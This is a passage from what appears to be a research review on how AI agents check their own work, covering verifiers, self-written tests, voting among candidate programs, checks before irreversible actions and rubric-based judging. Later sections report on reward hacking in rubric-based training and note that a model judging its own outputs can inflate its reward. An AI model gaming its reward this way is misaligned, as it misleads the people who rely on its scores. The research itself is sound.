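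Testing against the reference solution alone would have revealed the flaws in all of these verifiers, but the agents didn't have it and could only test their verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves.

### Why the agents' own tests missed the errors

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty GPT-6-astra verifiers that rejected correct solutions because of a condition the task didn't require. Eight had passed the agent's tests only because every correct solution the agent tried happened to satisfy the unnecessary condition. They chose the 16 cases to explain failures, so these counts don't show how common each cause is.

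One of these concerned a bug in Django, the web framework. To stop patches from interfering with the tests, the verifier rejected changes to any file named `__init__.py`. The agent tested the verifier on its own correct patch, which edited `query.py`, and the verifier accepted it. The agent also fixed problems with subprocesses, patch formatting and resets until every verdict was as expected. But all four correct patches in the hidden cases edited an ordinary source file named `__init__.py`, so the verifier rejected them. The same model, run in a different harness, wrote a verifier that protected only the test files. That verifier accepted all four correct patches and still rejected all ten incorrect ones.

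The useful test is a correct solution that varies something the task permits. More tests on incorrect solutions wouldn't have helped, because a wrong patch that edits `__init__.py` is correctly rejected, but for the wrong reason, so the test seems to confirm the faulty condition. In another case, a verifier written by Qwen3.7 Plus treated an omitted optional argument as empty, although the tool's definition gave it a default value. The agent's correct examples all supplied the argument, and a single correct example that omitted it would have revealed the mistake.

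No correct solution had ever passed the other eight verifiers, including the bank verifier. The agent did write a solution that was meant to pass the bank verifier, though that solution also omitted the dispute query. The test returned FAIL because the agent had used up its allowance of runs in the environment and couldn't replay the solution. It delivered the verifier anyway and acknowledged that it hadn't finished testing acceptance. A blocked test like this doesn't show whether the condition is right, so the agent should treat the condition as untested.

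### Harness and reasoning effort

Changing the harness often affected scores more than choosing a slightly better model. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, the best score of all 36 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harnesses differed in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so the results don't show which feature caused the changes.

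One pair of runs suggests a cause. A customer wanted to exchange a pair of earbuds, and Claude Opus 4.8 had to verify the resulting order. In the common harness, it worked out what the exchange should look like but never managed to carry it out, and its verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. In Claude Code, it performed the exchange and recorded the resulting database state. Its verifier used this record and accepted all nine correct solutions. Both verifiers rejected all eight incorrect ones.

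Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on VerifierBench, varied the harness while keeping the model fixed. On τ²-bench, agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 across seven existing harnesses. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a missing verdict counts as wrong. Their harness, which gave the agent nine rules for writing verifiers, reached 0.79. The rules included judging outcomes instead of implementation details and making each condition as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. Without the rules, agreement fell to 0.25 because the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct work. Even with the rules, the agent's verifiers accepted only 45% of reference solutions on a newer version of Terminal-Bench.

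Yin and colleagues found that raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high barely helped. Its score rose by 0.5 points in one harness and fell by 1.3 in another. Verifiers for code improved, but those for database-like tasks got worse. Part of the reason may be that the agent had 20 runs in the environment per task for both exploring and testing. In the common harness, it exceeded this limit on 4 of 127 tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, the high-effort agent had used up its runs before it first wrote the verifier. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some runs for testing the final version, which seems sensible, though they haven't measured how much it would help.

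### Test suites that fail correct code

Ordinary test suites have the same problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into sequences of requests. Four models each wrote eight test suites for one request per project, using only the specification. The developers' own correct implementation passed just 30% to 56% of the suites. Some of these failures may come from suites that didn't run, since only 76% to 89% were executable.

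Claude Fable 5's suites were the most likely to pass the correct code (56%) but caught only 13% of the wrong implementations, the lowest share of any model. GLM-5.2's caught the highest share, 84%, and passed the correct code 42% of the time. The figures for wrong implementations are very uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. In a related experiment, ten models could write tests while reviewing pairs of implementations, one right and one wrong. Their suites passed the right one and failed the wrong one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. This fits another of Cuadron and Gupta's findings, that an agent's work is barely less likely to be wrong when it passes the agent's own tests.

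A suite that fails the developers' code may still be reasonable, because models wrote the specifications and may have left out something the developers knew. Tests written by people can also demand too much. When a model reran 1,733 doubtful failures from the main experiment, it attributed 795 of them to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. But an agent that revises its code to pass a suite that the developers' code fails may turn a correct implementation into a wrong one.

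### Filtering a thousand attempts

Suppose someone has 1,000 attempts at various tasks, of which 200 are correct, and wants to keep only the correct ones. At their average rates, GPT-6-astra's verifiers accept 67.4% of the 200 correct attempts, which is 135, and reject the other 65. They reject 94.6% of the 800 incorrect attempts and accept the other 43. This leaves 178 attempts, of which 76% are correct, up from 20% before filtering.

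That is a large improvement, but it depends heavily on the share of attempts that were correct to begin with. If only 20 of the 1,000 attempts had been correct, the same rates would keep about 13 correct attempts and 53 incorrect ones. The improvement also depends on the kind of task. The table applies GPT-6-astra's rates for each kind to the original 200 correct and 800 incorrect attempts.

| Kind of task | TPR | TNR | Correct kept | Incorrect kept | Share of kept that is correct |
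|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 67.4% | 94.6% | 135 | 43 | 76% |
| Function calls | 92.8% | 90.2% | 186 | 78 | 70% |
| Actions and their effects | 31.0% | 98.1% | 62 | 15 | 80% |
| Code changes | 78.3% | 97.5% | 157 | 20 | 89% |

The average also doesn't show how the lost correct attempts are spread across tasks. Suppose the 1,000 attempts cover 100 tasks, with ten attempts and two correct ones per task. If the verifiers rejected correct attempts independently at the average rate, they would reject both on about 11 tasks. But in one of the separate GPT-6-astra runs, with almost the same true positive rate (67.2%), the verifiers accepted every correct solution on 131 of the 222 tasks, some on 22 and none on 69. At those proportions, they would reject both correct attempts on about 31 of the 100 tasks.

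Those 31 tasks would contribute no correct examples to the filtered set, however many more attempts someone collected. If the verdicts served as training rewards, a model would get no credit for solving these tasks. Counting acceptances separately for each task therefore makes sense. A count of zero may mean that the task is too hard or that its verifier is broken, and running the verifier on a known correct solution can often show which.

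## Acting on the result: stopping, repairing and choosing

An agent can use the result of its check to stop when a candidate passes, repair a candidate that fails, choose one candidate from many, or hold back a planned action. How much it should trust the result depends on which of these it is doing and on how often the candidates it generates are correct.

### Stopping after a pass

To learn what a pass is worth, one needs to know whether the candidate was correct at the moment the agent checked it. The final result doesn't show this, because the agent may have changed the candidate afterwards. Luo and colleagues got around the problem by replaying recorded runs. Ten models each attempted the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, using a simple harness whose prompt didn't tell them to verify their work. The analysis had three steps:

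1. Three model-based judges read each record and found the first command after which the agent had a complete candidate, one that it could have submitted. A stub didn't count, but a finished program that gave the wrong answer did.
2. The judges classified the checks that followed, up to the first repair. The checks either exposed an error, found none, or gave no usable result.
3. Luo and colleagues replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on the outcome.

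In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that addition is commutative. It wrote a full proof and ran the proof checker, which reported an error in the base case. The agent corrected this step and stopped once the proof compiled. The first version failed the official tests and the last version passed, so this run counts as a detected and repaired error.

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
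|---|---|---|
| Agent checks its first complete candidate | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| Check exposes an error, if the candidate is wrong | 61.4% | 49–72% |
| Candidate is wrong, if the check exposes an error | 92.7% | 85–99% |
| Check finds no error, if the candidate is correct | 90.3% | 87–93% |
| Candidate is correct, if the check finds no error | 51.5% | 30–67% |
| Final solution is correct, after a detected error | 49.4% | 24–76% |

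These averages are easier to understand as counts. About 32% of first candidates were correct, so take 100 candidates, 32 correct and 68 wrong. The agents' checks pass 29 of the correct ones and raise a false alarm on the other 3. They expose errors in 42 of the wrong ones and miss the other 26. In total, 55 candidates pass, and 29 of those are correct. That is 53%, close to the measured 51.5%. (The two differ slightly because the measured figures are averages over models.)

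A pass therefore raises the chance that a candidate is correct from about one in three to about one in two. An agent that stops at its first pass will deliver nearly as many wrong solutions as right ones. Reported errors are much more reliable than passes, since 42 of the 45 are real.

A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct candidates among those that pass both to about 72%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. Running the same test again adds almost no information. After a pass, it is more useful to identify which requirements have not been tested yet.

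The agents repaired about half of the errors they exposed (21 of 42). Those repairs alone would bring the number of correct solutions to 53, but the measured final accuracy was 57%. The remaining improvement must have come from elsewhere, such as from agents that kept working on a candidate after its first checks found nothing wrong. Across the ten models, repair success and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98, though a generally capable model would do well on both.

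A candidate that passes a model's own checks is more likely to be correct when the model is stronger, apparently because stronger models write more correct candidates rather than better checks. GPT-5.5 started with four times as many correct candidates as the small model Qwen3.5-9B, and 64% of the candidates it passed were correct, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-9B. But GPT-5.5 exposed errors in only 50% of its wrong candidates, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in 70%. GPT-5.5 probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones it does make are harder to catch.

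These figures depend on the judges' definitions. Confirming that a file exists was enough for a pass, so some passes came from minimal checks. The judges also counted an error as exposed whenever the output plainly showed it, even if the agent overlooked it. The 61.4% may therefore overstate what agents notice, and some failed repairs may be cases where the agent never saw a problem. The judges agreed with human-corrected labels 77% to 87% of the time, on a set of only 20 runs.

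### Whether writing more tests helps

If passes are weak evidence, agents that write more tests may not solve more problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using 5,000 runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The agents worked through a command line, and their prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the rest to the model.

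| Model | Runs with a new test file | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still ranked near the top, while the model that wrote them most often ranked fifth. Agents ran their new tests 6.5 times per issue on issues they failed to solve, compared with 4.8 on issues they solved. Neither pattern shows that tests are useless, because the models differ in many other ways and hard issues need more testing.

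Many of these files were only partly tests. Excluding GPT-5.2, which wrote too few to analyse, the files contained 44,196 statements that printed a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. A printed value has no oracle, so the agent has to judge whether it is right without having committed to an answer beforehand. In the Django example from SWE-PROOF, an assertion would have forced the agent to write down the text it expected for a rejected date.

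To measure the effect of test writing more directly, Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the prompt for four models. They told two models to write at least one new test file and told the other two not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Issues where test writing changed as instructed | Issues resolved | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
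| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of resolved issues is statistically significant. The GPT-5.2 result is the most informative, since nearly every run gained a test file and the total stayed the same. The model solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, which may be little more than the usual variation between runs.

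The case against tests is weaker for the two models that stopped writing them. Both solved fewer issues, and the intervals include a loss of about six points. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing tests as instructed, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. Testing may therefore have some benefit, although a subgroup selected by the agent's behavior can mislead. Each model ran only once per prompt, and software versions differed between some runs.

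The experiment also covers only new test files. An agent told to write none could still run the project's existing tests or try out its fix with a one-line command. For agents that work on mature projects, it is reasonable to conclude that requiring a new test file for every fix helps little by itself, and that forbidding new test files saves a lot of tokens at some risk. These conclusions may not apply to an agent that writes a program from scratch, because it has no existing tests to run.

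### When the test and the code disagree

When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether to change the code or the test. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, studied how often that decision goes wrong. Four models wrote a program and ten tests for each problem from the description alone, ran the tests and revised the program for up to two rounds. The feedback took one of three forms:

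- The verdict only, meaning that the program was wrong and needed repair.
- The details of a failed test: its input, the expected output and the actual output.
- The intermediate states, meaning the values of the program's variables before and after each straight stretch of code. The model saw the test's input but neither the expected output nor the verdict.

In the third form, the record of the faulty `merge` running on 9–10 and 10–11 would show that the second interval starts at 10, the last merged period ends at 10, and the function added a new period instead of extending the old one. The model would then have to decide from the specification whether that step was right. Because the model never sees an expected output, a wrong one can't lead it to a wrong repair.

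The table gives the share of problems solved after two rounds on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests.

| Model | No revision | Trusted tests, details | Own tests, details | Own tests, verdict only | Intermediate states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 74.4% |
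| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 79.3% | 82.3% |

Every model improved when it debugged with trusted tests and got worse when it debugged with tests it had written itself. The models could evidently repair programs, so the self-written tests caused the harm. About 90% of the expected outputs GPT-4o wrote for HumanEval were correct, but only 59% of problems had no wrong outputs, and a single wrong output is enough to fail a correct program. GPT-4o's tests rejected 43% of its programs, and more than three quarters of the rejected programs were correct.

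Details of the failure did more harm than the verdict alone. A model told only that its program failed may review the program and change little, whereas a wrong expected output gives it a specific wrong target. Intermediate states did little harm, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, they raised every model's score by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

GPT-4o gained more on LiveCodeBench, 3.1 points, from the pass/fail results of its own tests. More of its programs there were wrong to begin with, so a failed test more often meant that the program was wrong. About 62% of the programs that failed its tests were incorrect, compared with 23% on HumanEval.

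The terminal agents' error reports were right 93% of the time, while those here were rarely right, partly again because more of the candidates here were correct. If the terminal agents' checks had judged a set of programs that were 88% correct, as GPT-4o's were, only about 46% of their error reports would have been right. The rest of the difference comes from the checks themselves. GPT-4o's tests failed 38% of its correct programs, while the terminal agents raised false alarms on about 10% of correct candidates. A terminal agent can often see that a proof doesn't compile or a server doesn't respond, without having to predict an exact output. The models tested here are also much older, and newer ones should predict outputs better.

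An agent whose first attempts are usually right should therefore be more suspicious of a failing test than one whose first attempts are usually wrong. Either agent should find the sentence in the specification that supports the test's expected result before editing the code.

A system can also filter out bad feedback before the agent sees it. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several slow reference programs for a problem and runs them all on about a thousand random inputs. For each input, it records which programs gave the most common output. It then applies a statistical method, first developed for human annotators, that estimates how error-prone each program is without knowing the right answers. It tests the candidate solution against the most reliable reference program, or falls back on another procedure if none looks reliable enough. With GPT-5.2 on 182 LiveCodeBench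 problems, already correct code received misleading feedback in an average of 14.0 cases, compared with 113.2 under a typical self-correction method. The method assumes that the reference programs make mistakes independently of one another.

### Choosing among candidates by agreement

The same assumption matters when an agent writes many candidates and has to pick one. If neither the programs nor the tests are trustworthy, the agent can look for programs and tests that agree with each other. CODET, the 2022 system by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, then returns any program from the top group.

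Suppose a model writes eight versions of `merge` and six tests. Three tests use ordinary overlapping intervals and have correct expected results. The other three use touching intervals, which should merge under the specification. Two of these require the intervals to merge, and one wrongly requires them to stay separate.

| Group of programs | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 5 | 25 |
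| Uses `<` and keeps touching intervals separate | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Loses an hour when one interval contains another | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The correct group scores highest by a wide margin. Counting only the tests passed would also have picked it, but multiplying by the number of programs protects against a lone program that happens to satisfy several bad tests. The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and that incorrect programs rarely agree with one another. With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that time, the method raised the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt from 47.0% to 65.8%. On harder contest problems, the share rose from 0.7% to only 2.1%.

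Now suppose the model usually takes "overlapping" in its everyday sense. It writes the same three ordinary tests, but two of its tests for touching intervals require them to stay separate and only one requires them to be merged.

| Group of programs | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Uses `<` and keeps touching intervals separate | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Loses an hour when one interval contains another | 1 | 3 | 3 |

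The scores of the first two groups have swapped, and the system now returns a wrong program with the same apparent confidence as before. Generating a thousand more programs and tests from the same model would only widen the margin. The second assumption fails here, and the similar wrong solutions in the *Coding Triangle* experiments suggest that it often fails in practice.

One remedy is to check against something the model didn't write. *BACE* (2026), a system that develops programs and tests together over many rounds, uses the examples supplied with the task. If a group of programs fails one of these examples, the system lowers its confidence in both the programs and the tests that agree with them. In the second table, the leading group would fail a single example of touching intervals from the specification and lose its lead. An example of ordinary overlap wouldn't help, since both groups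 pass it.

### Filtering and weighting the tests

CODET gives every test the same weight, though some tests distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones much better than others. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a test's discriminating power, δ, as the probability that a correct program passes it minus the probability that an incorrect program does. If δ is negative, incorrect programs are more likely to pass the test than correct ones. A test with a wrong expected output may still have a positive δ, and a test that every program passes has a δ of zero, even if its expected output is correct.

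Nobody can compute δ without knowing which programs are correct, so ACES estimates it from the tests' agreement with one another. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by how many of the other tests they pass, and asks how often a program that passes the missing test ranks above one that fails it. Call that frequency L. Sun and colleagues prove that, on average,

L − ½ = c × δ

where c is positive as long as the remaining tests rank correct programs above incorrect ones more often than not. A value of L above one half then marks a useful test, and a value below it marks a misleading one.

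In the first `merge` example, removing the test that wrongly expects separate intervals puts the two programs that pass it below all six that fail it, so L is 0 and the test gets no weight. In the second example, removing the one test that rightly expects a merger puts the three programs that pass it below the five that fail it. L is again 0, so the method discards the only test that could have exposed the mistake. When most of the informative votes are wrong, c turns negative and the filter makes the majority's error worse.

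Weighting helps outside that situation. Sun and colleagues used about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo. On HumanEval, a random program was right 68.4% of the time, CODET's choice 78.1%, the program that passed the most tests 80.5%, and the better ACES variant's choice 84.2%. On the 14 problems with the worst tests in a second problem set, none of the compared methods solved more than one.

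A related method filters the test suite. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026), a model first writes only the inputs and set-up of each test. It then completes each test several times, and the system keeps the most common version. The model also writes several programs and revises each one by answering questions about its possible flaws. The system groups the programs much as CODET does, picks one from the best group and discards every test that this program fails.

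With three models on two sets of problems, this last filtering step raised the share of valid tests, those that pass on a trusted solution, from between 51% and 77% to between 84% and 91%. It kept about 90% or more of the valid tests, and line coverage fell by at most two percentage points. Having fewer invalid tests should make repair loops safer. But a valid test may still be too weak to catch anything, and the filter has the same weakness as the vote. In the second `merge` example, it would pick a program that uses `<` and delete the correct test for touching intervals.

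Taherkhani and colleagues also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. The largest group (28%) expected behaviour that the specification did not require. Another 19% called a function incorrectly, 15% came from misunderstanding the main logic, 12% from misreading an edge case, and 12% from an ambiguous or incomplete description. Voting among samples is good at removing random errors but much less likely to remove an invented requirement that the model repeats across samples.

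### Before an action that can't be undone

An agent can revise a program repeatedly, but it can't take back a payment or an email, so it has to check these actions before taking them, when there is no result to examine. A common approach is to list the conditions that the action depends on and confirm each one. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wrong action can pass every such check. For example, an agent asked to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

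Their system, BlackSwan, looks for evidence against the action instead. Reading data needs no approval, but each action that would change something goes through three steps:

1. Expect: the model predicts what this action alone would accomplish.
2. Suspect: it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong and ties each to a part of the proposed code, such as the list of recipients. It has to finish this list before gathering any new evidence.
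3. Test: it looks for the evidence, using only actions that change nothing, and marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.

A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action. The agent then drafts a replacement, which goes through the same steps. Deferred suspicions, such as a possible network failure, don't block the action because only carrying it out could settle them. In the dinner bill example, an agent that suspected someone on the guest list didn't attend would check the messages before asking anyone for money.

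Oh and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications in which an agent carries out requests for a fictitious user. With Qwen3.5-27B, an agent that acted without verification completed 58.4% of the harder tasks, and BlackSwan completed 84.7%. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence supporting each action, completed 63.5% when Oh and colleagues reimplemented it and 69.8% according to its developers. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

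A further experiment on the harder AppWorld tasks tested the direction of the search separately from the rule about writing suspicions down first. The model did not use extended reasoning.

| What the model looks for | Written down before testing | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action requires | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults made almost no difference unless the model first had to commit to a list of concerns. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model which raises and tests concerns at the same time tends to raise only those it can easily dismiss. Developers should therefore store the list outside the model's control and require a verdict on every item.

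BlackSwan blocked 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Its blocks seem well targeted, at least for the action that ends the task, which is the last chance to notice something missing. It blocked that action in 20.7% of the tasks that eventually failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD blocked it in 1.8% and 4.1%, so its blocks at that point did not help identify the tasks that would fail. Required changes that the agent never made were still the most common kind of error, with 16 per 100 tasks under BlackSwan and 25 under ACCORD, because a check on proposed actions has little chance of catching an action that is never proposed.

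On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the unverified agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The extra cost is easier to justify for a bank transfer than for an edit to a draft, and a builder can limit the procedure to actions that are hard to reverse. The procedure also can't resolve an instruction that has two reasonable meanings. In that case, the agent may raise the same suspicion against one draft after another, and Oh and colleagues propose treating the repetition as a sign that it should ask the user.

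## Writing rubrics where no program can judge

Suppose the agent has fixed `merge` and must now document it. A program can run the example calls in the text and compare the results, but judging the explanations takes a rubric. The agent should still use a program for every requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit, because a model's judgment is less reliable than a count.

### Deriving the criteria

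As with tests, the agent should write the criteria from the specification before it has a draft to defend. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives a prompt that takes a model through three steps:

1. Identify the type of task, the form of the output and the constraints that the prompt states.
2. Sketch what a strong answer has to cover and list the most likely ways to fail.
3. Write 4 to 7 questions, each of which a judge can check independently.

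The second step can reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. The specification of `merge` may not require the documentation to cover empty lists, but a list of likely failures would probably include leaving them out.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) adds five conditions for keeping a criterion. It must follow from the instruction or the type of task, substantively different good answers must be able to meet it, and it must stay useful for answers nobody has seen yet. It must also capture a condition of success or failure, and not repeat another criterion. Here is how some draft criteria for the documentation would fare:

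| Draft criterion | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Does the text say that touching intervals merge? | Keep it |
| Does the text avoid promising an order for the periods? | Keep it, because the specification allows any order |
| Does the text explain touching intervals and empty lists? | Split it in two |
| Does the text contain three examples? | Drop it, because good documentation may need only one |
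| Is the text clear? | Replace it with specific things a reader must be able to learn |

An agent can also test a rubric on sample answers. *Rubricon* (2026) drafts five rubrics and picks the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones. It then generates answers meant to satisfy this rubric, looks for defects in them and turns the defects into new criteria. Finally, it removes criteria that weak or evasive answers can meet. For `merge`, an answer might make every required statement but also falsely claim that the function changes the list it receives. If this answer passes, the rubric needs a criterion about false statements.

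### Applying them item by item

In the simplest procedure, a model receives the task, the answer and one question, and replies yes or no. *Autorubric* (2026) makes a separate call for each combination of judge and criterion. Asking all the questions in one call uses less compute, but *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that answers to batched yes-or-no questions were heavily skewed towards "yes", while answers from separate calls were closer to human answers. An agent that checks its draft against all the criteria in one call therefore risks accepting a draft that fails some of them.

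*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited the answer with something it didn't state, and in 29.4% the judge accepted a related claim or a loose match of topic. A weak judge made about seven times as many errors as a strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Putting one requirement in each rubric item should prevent many of the errors on criteria with several parts. Making the judge quote the passage that meets the criterion might help when it credits unstated content, though the paper didn't test this.

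### Scores, weights and revisions

Yes-or-no items are easier to apply and to dispute than scores, but some qualities come in degrees. If an agent uses scores, it should define each level. *RARE* (2026), which grades screenplays, requires every integer score to be defined by evidence from the script. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* combines both approaches, with hard rules that an answer must meet to be acceptable and principles that it can satisfy to a degree. This is a sensible default because good writing can't make up for a missed requirement.

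Criteria can also have different weights, and some can describe faults. Mahmoud and colleagues use this formula:

reward = (weight of desired properties present + weight of faults absent) ÷ total weight

Suppose the documentation rubric gives a weight of 3 to covering touching intervals, 1 to covering empty lists and 4 to avoiding false statements. A text that covers both topics but contains a false statement scores 4/8, or 0.5. With equal weights it would score 0.67.

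An agent that fixes its criteria before drafting can't adapt them to its draft, but it may not yet know enough to write good ones. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains research agents, notes that a rubric written from a model's memory may lack the knowledge needed to judge what the agent finds, so it revises its rubrics as evidence comes in. Revision can also introduce errors. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), the rubric writer copied two existing criteria word for word and reversed their signs, so each copy cancelled out its original. To guard against bad revisions, *SkillCoach* (2026), which writes rubrics for the key steps of an agent's work, has a model propose a change based on ten recorded runs and adopts it only if it passes a test on other runs.

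### Partial credit and the judge's errors

An agent can require every item to pass or give credit for each one. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, analyse partial credit in a training method called Soft-RLVR. A model turns each prompt into a checklist of K yes-or-no items, and the reward is the share that a judge passes:

reward = items judged as met ÷ K

In their example, a prompt requires the response to consist of three bullet points, mention Paris, and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements gets 2/3, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it 0. If every attempt misses at least one requirement, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing from them, but partial credit can still give better attempts higher scores.

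Averaging also reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. The average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), which is 0.05 for five items. But a judge that misunderstands an answer may get several items wrong for the same reason. If each verdict has variance v and any two have correlation r, the variance of the average is

v × (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

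With five items and v = 1/4, a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.15. A correlation of 1 raises it to 0.25, the same as for a single verdict. Averaging also does not correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient.

Partial credit rewards incomplete work. Dash and colleagues define the gap as the share of requirements met minus the strict score, which is 1 for a complete answer and 0 otherwise. The gap is 2/3 in the Paris example, and adding rubric items doesn't remove it.

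To see which effect matters more, the researchers tested two judges on answers from a model they were about to train. The prompts had requirements that a program could check, so the right verdicts were known.

| Judge | TPR, whole answer | TPR, single items | TNR, whole answer | TNR, single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.7% | 87.3% | 66.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 86.0% | 70.9% | 71.2% |

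Judging single items made the judges much better at recognising correct work and slightly better at rejecting incorrect work. The figures for whole answers may understate the judges' accuracy, because a judge can reject an answer for a reason the program doesn't check. For example, it might reject a list of science fiction books because it considers *1984* political fiction.

The next table applies the smaller judge's rates to a task with three requirements, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. The error is the average squared distance from the strict result.

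| Requirements met | Strict result | Average checklist reward | Checklist error | Average whole-answer reward | Whole-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The checklist is further from the strict result than the whole-answer verdict only for the nearly complete answer. Even there, it gives a larger gap between complete and nearly complete work (0.20 compared with 0.14), with less noise. The larger gap and lower noise matter because the training procedure compares attempts at the same task.

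A score of 0.68 doesn't mean that the work is finished, so an agent needs a different rule for deciding when to stop. If it stops only when all three items pass, then at the same rates it would accept 67% of complete answers and 22% of answers that miss one requirement. With eight items, it would accept only 34% of complete answers. Long checklists therefore need a more accurate judge or a second check of any item that fails.

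In training, the benefit of checklists depended on the judge. Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model, and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The model scored 73.89% before training. With the 20B judge, it reached 84.20% using checklists and 80.80% using whole-answer verdicts. With the 120B judge, whole-answer verdicts did slightly better than checklists, at 85.58% compared with 85.00%.

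### How much the checklist matters

Dash and colleagues also varied who wrote the checklists while keeping the judge fixed. They prompted the writer to produce questions whose answers would all be "yes" if and only if the response was correct, and to leave out anything inessential. The table shows IFEval scores after 200 training steps.

| Source of the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
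| The model before training | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| The true constraints | 85.90% | 86.58% |

With the 20B judge, the model's own checklists produced only about a tenth of the gain that the true constraints did. The prompts stated these constraints explicitly, so the small model was bad even at listing the instructions it had been given. A better judge made up for much of the loss, and exact rule-based rewards reached 87.20%. The judges in this comparison stayed fixed, whereas a model that also acts as the judge in its own training can raise its reward just by approving more of its own outputs. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of task, and a stronger agent would presumably write better checklists.

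### What self-written rubrics leave out

Most real tasks also have requirements that the prompt doesn't state. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied these in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. They favoured difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Models then had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human one.

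| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
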